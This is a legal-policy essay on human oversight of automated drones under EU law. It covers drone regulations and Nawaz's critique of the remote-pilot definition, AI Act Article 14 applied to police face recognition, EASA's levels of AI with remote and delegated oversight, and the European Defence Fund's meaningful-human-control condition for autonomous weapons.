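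SORA also has containment requirements, which aim to keep a failing drone away from neighbouring areas. Even the lowest standard requires the operator to show either that no probable single failure, including one in an outside system, could take the drone out of its operational volume, or that the drone would leave the volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. At the highest standard, that rate falls to less than once in 10,000 hours. A broken radio link is an obvious failure to plan for.

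Hostile interference gets less attention. EASA removed the detailed cybersecurity requirements from the international version because it considered them disproportionate, and it particularly recommends a vulnerability assessment only above level III. Operators still have a general duty under Regulation 2019/947 to protect against unauthorised access. Hijacking the link stops the pilot from intervening, just as a broken antenna does, so leaving the detail to a recommendation seems too lax.

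SORA is also unclear about autonomous operations. EASA acknowledges there that highly automated drones may fly "without allowing the intervention of a remote pilot", but it treats an operation as "in control" only if the crew can manage it. Taken literally, this rule would mean that a flight in which nobody could intervene is out of control from take-off, which can't be what EASA means.

### The pilot in U-space

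Regulation 2021/664 applies in airspace that a member state has designated as U-space. Certified companies there must provide four services: network identification of drones, information about airspace limits, flight authorisation and traffic information. They must keep checking authorisations against new airspace restrictions and crewed traffic, and update or withdraw them where necessary.

Suppose an air ambulance heads for the village while the medicine drone is halfway there. The service provider sends out the helicopter's position, and the drone's operator must act to avoid a collision. Because this duty falls on the operator, Regulation 2021/664 does not require a person to read the message. The operator's software could receive it and turn the drone. Regulation 2019/947 still requires the designated pilot to avoid crewed aircraft, so the pilot may be responsible for a manoeuvre that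 the software made without human input.

### Nawaz's three criticisms

Nawaz criticises all three regulations in his 2025 article. In a 2024 talk, he gave two reasons for human oversight of drones: keeping flights safe and making it possible to attribute responsibility.

He first argues that the definition of a remote pilot permits a less meaningful human presence. A person watching an automatic flight qualifies by monitoring the course and remaining able to change it. The definition does not require the person to understand what the software is doing, have enough time to react, or be free of other work. An employee who glances at the drone's position on a screen every few minutes and has a working "return" button could therefore count as the pilot.

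This is partly right, because "monitoring" is an activity, so an employee who never looks at the screen does not meet the definition, and pilots in the specific category must be trained in situational awareness and workload. But the definition covers only the drone's course, so the pilot of the medicine drone could meet it without being able to stop the package from dropping.

His second criticism is that the law treats autonomous operations paradoxically. The provisions fit together like this:

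1. In an autonomous operation, the remote pilot is unable to intervene.
2. The operator must still allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks in every phase of the flight.
3. One of those tasks is to discontinue the flight when continuing it may endanger others.
4. A person who can discontinue the flight can intervene.

If the operator gives the task to a person who can carry it out, that person looks very much like a remote pilot, and the operation no longer looks autonomous. Nawaz therefore calls the provision for autonomous operations potentially redundant.

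The Regulation does not require the operator to allocate every task to a human, so software could have the task of ending the flight while a manager has the responsibility for it. This removes the contradiction, but it makes the manager responsible for a decision that no person can take during the flight. The manager can only influence it beforehand, by choosing the software and its settings. If the drafters meant this kind of advance control, they should have written it into the rule.

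Third, Nawaz finds the design rules on pilot intervention inadequate. A pilot can intervene only if the maker has built in a suitable display, timely warnings and a command that overrides the software, and an operator usually cannot add these later. Nawaz wants the rules to cover designers more explicitly.

Regulation 2019/945 contains some such requirements. Drones for the two standard scenarios must warn the pilot when the link is failing and must have a means of ending the flight that works independently of the automatic flight control. One class in the open category, used mainly for model flying, may not have automatic control modes beyond basic stabilisation and help with a lost link. For most other uncertified drones in the specific category, including the medicine drone, the Regulation leaves the required technical features to the operational authorisation. The medicine drone's maker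 therefore has no general duty under drone law to let a pilot override the software, so Nawaz's criticism is strongest for the flights that depend most on automation.

### Graded autonomy

Nawaz proposes rethinking the different human roles and the "operation-centric" approach of EU drone law, which regulates the flight more than the machine. He would also redefine the key terms and strengthen the design rules. He expects law to have only a limited role in making self-operating drones safe, according to PRIO's *Safe integration of civil drones*, a summary of his doctoral project.

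His 2024 article develops one part of the remedy, treating autonomy as a matter of degree. Nawaz argues that the all-or-nothing definition makes the law lag behind the technology, hinders better safety rules, and fits badly with the EU's approach to AI. The first two problems are connected. If legal consequences follow only when the pilot loses all ability to intervene, a drone can take over nearly everything else without its legal status changing, and regulators have no obvious point at which to add duties. As for the third, the AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy".

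Nawaz's earlier slides, *Autonomy A definitional Challenge in Drone Regulation*, also discuss the consequences for drone traffic and compare drones with self-driving cars, autonomous ships and weapons. Engineers commonly grade automation in cars from 0 to 5, and the International Maritime Organization has distinguished four degrees of autonomy for ships. EASA, which drafts the drone rules, already has its own levels for AI in aviation.

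A scale would help with the case of the employee with the "return" button. At a level where the drone flies itself and a person watches, the law could require a minimum picture quality, a maximum delay and a limit on the watcher's other work. A scale would help less with the pilot who can only order a landing, because someone would still have to decide whether that pilot is supervising the drone or is merely able to end its flight.

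### The reply from risk-based regulation

Defenders of the present system can answer that such detail does not belong in a general rule. A ten-second delay that is harmless over an empty moor is dangerous over a school, so a single definition of adequate supervision would be too strict for one flight or too lax for the other. The authority sees the actual route, the drone and the crew. It can set conditions on the pilot's competence and the drone's technical features, and it must refuse an authorisation if the precautions are not robust enough. On this view, the definition of a remote pilot only has to identify the person, because the authorisation sets out what that person must be able to do.

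This is a good answer for riskier flights in the specific category, where the required evidence covers the interface and recovery from error. A scale of autonomy also could not replace risk assessment, since a highly automated drone over the sea may endanger nobody. But the answer depends on an authority examining the flight, and often no authority examines it in depth. Open-category flights need no authorisation. For standard scenarios, the authority's only check before the flights begin is that the declaration is complete. Some certificate holders authorise their own flights, and at level III the evidence on the interface can be a declaration.

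SORA's purpose also limits the reply, because the method counts deaths among people not involved in the flight and leaves privacy and non-fatal injuries to other assessments. If the medicine drone drops its package on a child and breaks her arm, SORA does not measure that injury. An authority could still require the pilot to confirm each drop, but applying SORA would not lead it to do so.

Case-by-case decisions are also hard to predict. According to an annex to the European Commission's *A Drone Strategy 2.0 for a Smart and Sustainable Unmanned Aircraft Eco-System* (2022), operators risk having an authority place their flight in the certified category when they had planned for the specific one. A few binding minimum requirements for the pilot's view and commands could make the outcome more predictable without replacing the risk assessment. Authorisations cannot resolve the paradox of autonomous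 operations, because the fault is in the binding text.

### Changes in 2026

The 2026 changes and drafts described above do not change either definition or what a pilot must be able to do during a flight. In practice, though, the proposed "U-space light" would make more pilots depend on their screens.

Outside the EU, the UK Law Commission made a more direct proposal. Its *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) recommended moving some of the pilot's responsibilities to the operator in autonomous operations. This would settle part of the question that Regulation 2019/947 leaves open when it requires an operator to allocate a pilot's duties even when there is no pilot. The Law Commission found too many unknowns to make a recommendation on the remaining responsibilities, so it set out several possible models.

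## Effective oversight under the AI Act and in aviation rules

Civil drone law identifies the person who must be able to intervene, but it specifies little about what that person must see, understand or have the authority to do. Article 14 of the AI Act is more specific. It covers high-risk AI systems, which on a drone mainly means software that identifies people. It affects the software that flies the drone only indirectly, because the Commission has to take Article 14 into account when it writes aviation rules.

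In the fairground example, the police use a drone to look for a missing six-year-old girl. The drone sends video to a van, where software compares faces in the crowd with photographs of the girl and shows possible matches to an officer. A colleague flies the drone. The force has obtained the authorisation required for live face recognition. From 2 December 2027, subject to the transitional rules, Article 14 will govern the design of the matching software and Article 26 how the force uses it.

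### What the provider has to design for

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies or other legal persons) can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively". On the ordinary reading of "in use", a provider whose software only produced a weekly error report would not comply, because nobody could oversee the software while the drone was flying.

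Under Article 14(2) of the AI Act, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For example, even an accurate matching system used to find a child will sometimes pick out the wrong one, and officers may then stop a father carrying his own daughter.

The aim of human oversight extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces, this means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider that sells its software for finding missing people should therefore expect an officer to leave it running after the missing person is safe, or to add photographs of wanted men because the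 drone is already in the air.

### Built-in measures and measures for the deployer

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

For the fairground software, built-in measures might include showing the face from the drone beside the reference photograph and blocking comparisons of faces only a few pixels wide. Measures for the police might include a maximum flying height and a break for the officer every half hour. The provider puts these in the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges the police to follow.

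A provider has an incentive to rely on instructions in the manual rather than functions in the software, since a warning about small faces costs less than a function that rejects them. The phrase "when technically feasible" suggests that the provider should build in the measures it can, but the paragraph does not expressly give built-in measures priority.

The preamble to the Act adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override, and should help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary published by In Principle, infers from "where appropriate" that lawmakers did not mean to require these functions of every provider. That seems right, but it would be hard to argue that the functions are inappropriate for software that can lead police to stop someone.

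A 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for some products in Section A of Annex I, if the law governing the product protects people at least as well. The fairground software does not qualify, because it is classified as high-risk based on its use.

### Five abilities

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

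| Ability | The officer in the van |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the software does badly with old photographs, and notices when it has produced no alerts for twenty minutes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that a match on the screen makes two children look more alike |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 0.83 measures similarity and does not mean an 83% chance that this is the child |
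| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can reject a match, or go back to searching by eye |
| Intervene or stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state | Can switch off the matching at once |

An officer can misinterpret the output even when the software's error rate is low. If the software compares 5,000 visitors and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces about five false alerts and at most one correct one. An officer who treats every alert as probably correct will therefore be wrong most of the time. A provider that supplies the error rate without explaining that most alerts will be false has arguably not enabled the officer to interpret the output.

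The wording on automation bias is weak. The provider must enable the officer to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the software, but a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives this awareness as an example of what traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

Stopping the system raises a question specific to drones, namely what has to stop. Article 14 applies to the matching software, so the stop command need only end the matching, and the drone can stay in the air. But if the software has already sent a mistaken match to a patrol officer's phone, switching it off in the van does not stop the officer from approaching the wrong family. A safe state should therefore include withdrawing alerts that nobody has acted on yet, although the text of the article does not settle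 this.

### The two-person check

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the preamble, one of them may be the person operating the system, they may work for different bodies, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

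The requirement that the officers check matches "separately" is important. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 30 out of 100 false matches. If they judge independently, about 9 of the 100 get past both. If the second officer just follows the first, all 30 do, and the second check catches no errors. The software should therefore hide the first officer's verdict until the second has decided. The paragraph contains no such rule, but it is hard to see how the checks could be separate without it.

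The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception depends on a law, so the police cannot decide for themselves during an operation that it applies. However, police forces and border authorities are the most likely users of remote biometric identification, so national parliaments could exempt most of the systems the rule was meant to cover.

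The fairground search is probably the strongest case for an exemption. Sending an officer to look at a child is an "action", so the rule literally requires two confirmations before anyone sets off, even though the child may be near an exit. A mistake would cause a family only brief awkwardness. If the police were looking for a murder suspect and meant to arrest whoever the software identified, a mistake would be far worse and the case for an exemption much weaker. A national law that exempted all police identification without distinguishing between these cases would fit badly with a proportionality test.

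An exemption removes the two-person check, but the rest of Article 14 still applies. Article 5 separately prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based solely on the output of a live identification system.

### What the police have to do

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers. For the force at the fairground, the main ones are these:

- Follow the instructions for use. If they limit flights to 50 metres, the force may not match faces from 90.
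- Assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. The force chooses the photographs, and a picture of the girl at age two is poor input.
- Monitor the software. If the force has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.
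- Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Authority is the requirement a police force is most likely to fail. Suppose a commander orders patrols to respond to every match scoring above 0.8. The provider has done its job, because the constable in the van can still press "reject", but patrols at the fairground will respond anyway. The force has then assigned oversight to somebody without the authority to exercise it.

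Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's measures. It sets no limit on how many drones one officer may oversee and no minimum hours of training. If the provider's instructions do not cover these points either, the force decides them.

Suppose the girl turns up safe but says that a man tried to lead her away. The next day the police run the recorded video through the software to look for a known suspect. This is "post-remote" identification, which has different rules. The police must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If the police waited only a few minutes before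 running a live search, it would still count as "real-time", because the definition includes limited short delays to prevent circumvention.

### Approving and supervising

Article 14 mostly describes a person who watches a running system and can correct it. Baum and Laux call this *corrective* involvement, because the person can only change or stop what happens by default. Under the two-person check, however, the police need two people's approval before they act. This is *constitutive* involvement, because the output depends on the people who approve it.

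Whether human oversight is corrective or constitutive can depend on the process being examined. At the fairground, the software produces matches even if the officer does nothing, so the officer's role in the matching is corrective. But patrols move only after two officers have confirmed the match, so their role in the police response is constitutive.

Baum and Laux hold that oversight is always corrective. On this view, an officer who confirms matches carries out part of the process rather than overseeing it. The wording of paragraph 5 fits this view well, because the two-person check applies "in addition" to the other measures.

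An officer who only approves matches may protect people less than one who supervises the software. The approving officer can keep a false match from leading to a wrongful stop, but cannot help a child whom the software failed to flag, because no match appears on the screen. An officer who sees one match at a time may also miss a pattern, such as alerts that keep falling on children with darker skin. A supervisor can notice such a pattern, or a lack of alerts, and then replace the photograph, bring the drone lower or turn the matching off.

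The approver's judgement may also suffer. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions and sometimes made them worse, even though people formally took part in each one. An officer who must clear a queue of alerts before anyone can search the next row of stalls also has a reason to click through them quickly.

When a person must approve each action, nothing happens if that person isn't paying attention, and delaying a stop or arrest is usually less harmful than making one by mistake. It is therefore sensible for the police to require approval before officers approach anybody, and to have a supervisor who isn't also processing the requests.

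Small forces may have only one person for both jobs. Baum and Laux accept that this can be unavoidable and suggest two remedies. The software can show where the officer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The organisation can also add further layers of oversight, in which people outside the van review patterns and check compliance.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller et al., 2026) describes layers of oversight for air traffic control. Experienced controllers keep testing the AI and compare findings across sectors to identify common errors. Developers study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected, and safety engineers trace the causes of the problems that controllers report. A police force could do much of this with its logs. If officers confirmed 98% of matches in a year and half of the confirmed matches turned out to be wrong, the logs would reveal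 what no single officer could have seen, that the officers' checks were catching few of the wrong matches.

Timing also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of corrective involvement:

- *Synchronous*: a person watches the system and can change a particular output before it takes effect.
- *Asynchronous*: a person reviews results afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future.
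- *Anticipatory*: a person sets limits before the system runs, then inspects how it behaved and revises them.

A setting that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as ordinary design, not anticipatory involvement. This distinction matters when EASA proposes to remove the person from the flight altogether.

### The contrast with data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation. Baum and Laux observe that Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a human was present in the decision chain, while Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether the human was an effective overseer. An inattentive official who approves everything might satisfy the wording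 of Article 22 but would fail Article 14.

The contrast is slightly overstated. Courts can examine what lies behind a formal approval, and the Court of Justice has read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, which Baum and Laux mention, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Data protection authorities have also long maintained that human involvement must be meaningful. The AI Act uses the same model in places, since its rules on live and later face recognition prohibit adverse decisions based "solely" on the output.

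Article 22 would not normally apply to the police at the fairground, because a separate directive, 2016/680, covers personal data in law enforcement. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* might also apply to Article 11. If patrols detained whoever the software matched and the confirming officers never rejected a match, a defence lawyer could argue that the software had made the decision. No Court of Justice ruling on drones resolves this question.

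### EASA's levels of AI

EASA has been working out what requirements like these would mean for machines that fly. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI in aviation into four levels according to the relationship between the system and its human user. The medicine drone could contain all of them:

| Level | EASA's description in brief | Example on the medicine drone |
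|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct interaction with the user and no link to decisions | Software cleans up noisy sensor readings |
| 1 | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decisions | Software marks a child in the garden, and the pilot decides whether to drop the package |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The drone picks a way round a crane while the pilot watches |
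| 3 | Operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | The drone completes the delivery, and a person responds to alarms or nobody does |

EASA's level numbers do not match those of the six JARUS levels. A function that the machine performs under the pilot's supervision is JARUS level 3 but roughly EASA Level 2.

EASA's boundaries between levels are useful because they mark changes in the kind of role the human has, a difference that Baum and Laux criticise older scales for hiding. At Level 1, the human still makes every decision, so the involvement is constitutive. At Level 2, the system acts and the human can override it, so the involvement is corrective. At Level 3, nobody has to watch any more.

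EASA's guidance on the human role overlaps with Article 14 but goes further in places. EASA wants the role to be clear and workable, with provision for training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and it rejects the idea that "simply placing a human 'in the loop'" is enough. It is also concerned about people trusting a system too little, whereas Article 14 mentions only over-reliance. A pilot who ignores a correct collision warning because the last five were false can also cause an accident.

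The "stop" ability needs the most adaptation for drones. Software in a van can halt, but a drone that halts its navigation at 100 metres may fall on someone. Its safe state therefore has to be an action, such as hovering or landing in a field, and the right action changes during the flight. An aviation version of Article 14 would have to require a safe state for each phase of flight, not just a single stop button.

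EASA also suggests that an AI tool used on the ground by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. For a route planner, staff would meet this condition by checking each route against the map and the airspace data, but glancing at the route on screen and accepting it should not count.

### The status of EASA's documents

None of these documents binds anyone yet:

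| Document | Date | Scope | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Strategy and the four levels | Plan |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Proposal; EASA's replies to comments pending |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques | Draft guidance; consultation closed on 12 August |
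| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general specifications to each aviation domain | Still to come |

The guidance still has some practical force. In Issue 02, EASA warns that the paper is not "definitive or detailed guidance" and does not guarantee approval. But applicants can use it to prepare for certification until formal rules exist, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. A drone maker that wants EASA to approve an AI collision-avoidance system therefore has good reason to take it into account.

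NPA 2025-07 is a Notice of Proposed Amendment, a draft that EASA puts out for consultation before it adopts or recommends a text. EASA presents it as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 14. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA invited comments from both crewed and uncrewed aviation and allowed three months. The consultation ended somewhat later, in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA still had to respond to the comments.

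The proposal's legal form matters more than its date, because it would not bind operators or manufacturers on its own. Its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to "detailed specifications" with means of compliance and guidance, which EASA adopts itself. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the regulatory team at CAE, a flight-training company, which describes the proposal as setting high-level requirements instead of amending the rules for each sector. To turn these requirements into duties, the Commission would have to amend binding regulations, such as the 2019 drone regulations. It would have to take Article 14 into account only when it did so.

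Under its terms of reference for the project, EASA first drafts a general framework and accompanying guidance, then adapts the rules for the domains that Article 108 of the AI Act covers, including drones. The terms of reference also base the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so the resulting rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems that need nobody present.

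### Remote oversight

In its announcement of the June 2026 draft concept paper, EASA (2026) wrote that Level 3 allows operations in which the human user is "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay for lay readers on the paper's opening chapters, these possibilities correspond to Level 3A, at which a person safeguards the system from a distance, and Level 3B, at which no human takes part.

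The essay describes a form of oversight for each: *remote oversight*, in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts them, and *delegated oversight*, in which an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a human monitor. According to the essay, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14.

With remote oversight, one employee might be responsible for twenty drones delivering medicine. She does other work until a drone sends an alert, for example because it cannot detect whether the recipient's garden is clear. She then looks at the picture and decides whether the drone should drop the package.

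Whether this remote oversight meets Article 14 depends mostly on the alarm. The overseer must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, and she now relies on the system's own reports to do so. The drone alerts her if it classifies a shape in the garden with low confidence, but not if it misclassifies a child as a bush with high confidence. Remote oversight therefore covers only the problems the system can detect, and it often cannot detect the dangerous errors. A separate detector for the alarm would help, as would letting the overseer view any drone's camera image at any time, so that she could at least make spot checks.

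With those additions, remote oversight could probably satisfy Article 14 for some functions, because a natural person is available during use and has the power to intervene, and the abilities in paragraph 4 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". It would be poorly suited to releasing the package, where an error the system makes with high confidence can injure somebody before any alarm sounds.

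The definitions in drone law also don't fit remote oversight well. The employee can change a drone's course, so the flight is not an autonomous operation. But someone supervising an automatic flight counts as a remote pilot only if they monitor its course, and she does not do so until an alarm sounds. The flight therefore has no remote pilot, but it is not autonomous either. EASA's guidance cannot change this, because both definitions are in binding law.

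### Delegated oversight and "natural persons"

Delegated oversight removes the employee as well. On the medicine drone, a second computer might monitor the flight with its own camera and position receiver. It would block the release if it detected a person below and order a landing if the drone left its corridor. This second computer would be of little use unless it were independent of the first. If both used the same camera, a smear on the lens could obscure the view of both, and if their makers trained them on the same pictures, both might mistake a child for a bush.

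There is a serious case for oversight by a computer, even though Article 14 of the AI Act seems to rule it out by requiring that "natural persons" can oversee the system.

Article 14 aims to reduce risk, and a machine can do this better than a human for some functions. For example, no human can correct a swerve that lasts half a second. Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's autonomy and context, and the provider may build them into the system. An independent monitor could be such a measure. The essay describes a related idea from the draft paper, "net safety benefit", under which a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for a required assurance level one step lower, within firm limits. A regulator that accepts this reasoning has grounds to ask whether a monitor prevents more injuries than a tired employee supervising twenty drones.

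People also remain involved at other times, when they choose the monitor's limits, read its logs and revise it. Baum and Laux think such anticipatory control may remain viable where systems act too fast or on too large a scale for people to react. They also distinguish the deployer's operating time from the provider's, which runs from first deployment until the system goes out of service. If "in use" in paragraph 1 meant the provider's longer period, an engineer who adjusted the monitor once a week would be overseeing the drone during its use.

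The arguments against allowing software to act as the overseer are stronger. Articles 14 and 26 refer repeatedly to natural persons, and those words would have no effect if software could fill the role. Article 14(3) describes measures that *ensure* human oversight, so a built-in monitor can support the overseer but cannot be the overseer. Most of the abilities in Article 14(4) make no sense for a monitor. It has no automation bias to remain aware of, and it cannot decide that the company should not use the drone because there is a school fair next door.

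The longer reading of "in use" is also strained. Paragraph 4 requires that people be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation" and to interrupt the system, and an engineer working on Monday cannot do either for a delivery on Thursday. Baum and Laux leave open whether anticipatory control can meet their standard for an overseer, which includes conscious monitoring.

If the monitor is itself an AI system with a safety function, the reasons for overseeing the drone apply equally to the monitor, and adding a third computer to watch it would only repeat the problem. A maker could avoid this by using a simple monitor with fixed rules, such as one that cuts the motors at a boundary, because software that only executes rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. But a monitor that simple could not recognise a child, so it could do very little of what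 a watching human does.

Delegated oversight alone therefore cannot be enough for a system directly subject to Article 14, such as the fairground software. The police could use a second program to filter out doubtful matches, which might work very well, but a person would still have to oversee the result.

For flight functions, the Commission only has to take Article 14 into account, so with good reasons it could permit delegated oversight for collision avoidance. This would be a justified departure from Article 14 rather than compliance with it, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons". The stricter aim in the 2026 preamble would make a broad departure harder to defend than one limited to avoidance manoeuvres.

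One compromise is to put a person in charge of the automated monitors. That person would see which monitors had intervened that day and could ground the whole fleet if several had blocked a drop for no visible reason. This gives a natural person real power while the system is in use, though more over the fleet than over any single flight. It would probably be enough for navigation over open country, but when a drone is about to drop a package into a garden, the safety of a child below would still depend on two computers.

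EASA lists "Who remains responsible for the decision or action" among the questions that authorities could ask applicants about advanced automation. National authorities may have to answer it before any Level 3 rules exist, because drone law already permits autonomous operations in the specific category. A company can therefore apply today to fly deliveries that nobody supervises.

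## Military drones and meaningful human control

Neither the AI Act nor EU aviation law covers an army's attack drone, so Article 14 and EASA's levels of AI do not apply to it. Clapp explains in *Military drone systems in the EU and global context* that military operations, including those with drones, remain the exclusive competence of each member state. EU law's strongest provision on human control over armed drones is a condition for receiving research funding. Member states must also follow international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern how parties to a conflict may fight.

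The EU regulation uses the phrase "meaningful human control" in its funding condition but does not define the phrase. In debates on weapons, it usually means that humans exercise enough judgement in choosing and attacking targets for a person to be held responsible for the result.

### The condition in Article 10(6)

The European Defence Fund pays companies and institutes, usually from at least three countries, to develop defence technology together. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gives the Fund €9.453 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third of it for research and the rest for development.

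Article 10(6) of that regulation bars the Fund from supporting the development of products or technologies that international law prohibits. It also bars support for developing "lethal autonomous weapons" that lack the "possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in "strikes against humans". The Fund may still finance early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

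The second exclusion came from the European Parliament. Turek (2024) traces the change in wording in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the disarmament organisation Article 36. The Commission's proposal mentioned such weapons only in its preamble. Parliament moved the subject into the binding text, and all 27 governments voted for the final regulation. Turek infers that lawmakers thought existing international law was insufficient, since otherwise the first exclusion would have been enough. That is plausible, though they may also have wanted to avoid arguing over what international law already prohibits.

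Each phrase of the second exclusion lets some weapons through.

None of the regulation's 24 definitions covers "lethal autonomous weapons". The first exclusion covers "products and technologies", while the second mentions only weapons. A consortium that develops software for recognising soldiers in thermal images, but not the weapon itself, could therefore argue that the second exclusion does not apply. The argument is weak if the software has no other use, but much recognition software has other uses.

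The word **"possibility"** means that the weapon must allow human control, but nobody has to exercise it. Suppose a drone has one mode in which a soldier confirms each target and another in which the software attacks by itself. The first mode provides the possibility, so the drone is eligible for funding even if an army uses the second mode on every mission. The Commission could reasonably refuse funding if the confirmation mode would hardly ever work where the army intends to fight, because a mode that works only on a test range offers little real possibility of human control. The text permits this reading but does not require it.

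In the phrase "selection and engagement decisions", selection means choosing what to attack, and engagement means using force against it. The word "and" suggests that a person must be able to control both. The phrase does not mention the search that comes first. If software scans 400 people and shows an officer three, and the officer approves an attack on one, the weapon almost certainly meets this requirement, even though the officer never saw the 397 people the software discarded.

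Parliament's first version referred to "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final text dropped "individual", which makes it easier to argue that a commander who approves an attack on any armed person in a certain field has selected every armed person there as a target.

The exclusion covers only "strikes against humans", so a drone that attacks only objects is eligible for funding even if no person can control it. Clapp mentions the Israeli Harpy, which finds and destroys radar emitters by itself. A European version could be funded even though people work beside radars. Drones that attack tanks are a harder case, because the attacker expects to kill the crew inside. But "against humans" most naturally describes weapons aimed at people as such, so an autonomous drone that hunts tanks is probably eligible too.

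Early warning radars and drones that ram other drones do not strike people, so both would be eligible without the defensive clause. Either the clause only reassures their makers, or it also allows countermeasures that do hit people, such as an automatic gun that fires on anyone rushing the fence of a base. The words "without prejudice to" fit the first reading better. The second would leave a large gap, since most armies describe most of their weapons as defensive.

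### Screening and other EU money

A proposal that passes Article 10(6) can still fail the ethics screening under Article 7. According to Turek, applicants must state which of the weapon's functions they will automate and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, they must also explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process. The Commission examines the answers with independent experts, can write conditions into the funding agreement, and must reject proposals it considers ethically unacceptable.

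These questions cover much of what Article 10(6) leaves out, including the search and the attack on objects. But applicants answer them before the weapon exists, and the Fund does not pay for the use of weapons. The Commission is no longer involved when an army chooses which of the drone's two modes to use.

The condition also applies only to money from the Fund. A member state may develop the excluded weapon from its national budget, and the regulation does not affect national decisions on arms exports. Clapp describes SAFE, a newer scheme of €150 billion in EU-backed loans mainly for joint arms purchases, and a planned European defence industry programme that could support mass production of drones. Article 10(6) governs only "support from the Fund", so it does not apply to either programme. A drone bought with a SAFE loan has to meet a human-control condition only if SAFE's own rules or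 the loan agreement contain one. This matters because SAFE is almost sixteen times the size of the Fund and pays for weapons that armies will use soon.

A December 2025 amendment opened the Fund to Ukraine as an associated country. Ukrainian companies, some of which have more experience with autonomous attack drones than anyone in the EU, must now meet the same condition when they apply.

### Parliament's resolutions

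In non-binding resolutions, Parliament has asked for much more than the Fund's condition requires. Turek quotes a September 2018 resolution in which Parliament called for an international ban on developing, producing and using weapons that can strike "without meaningful human control". The proposed ban was not limited to strikes against humans, so it would cover the radar-hunting drone. According to Clapp, Parliament urged an EU-wide framework for military AI in a 2021 resolution. In February 2022, it insisted on negotiations for a treaty to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons". Parliament has also demanded independent investigations of reported civilian deaths from drone strikes and publication of the results.

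A member state that sends autonomous drones against enemy vehicles would go against Parliament's stated wishes but would not break EU law.

Turek draws a stronger conclusion from the governments' vote on the Fund. Some of them had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks but then accepted it in a binding EU law, which in her view shows that the term is legally workable. The vote does show that they accept the term as a condition on a shared budget, but accepting it as a limit on their own armed forces would be a much bigger step. Clapp finds no consensus within the EU on whether to regulate fully autonomous weapons.

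### The duties in humanitarian law

Three duties apply to every attack, whatever weapon the attacker uses.

*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object can be a military objective by its nature, like a tank, or because of its location, purpose or use, like a farmhouse that soldiers are using as a command post.

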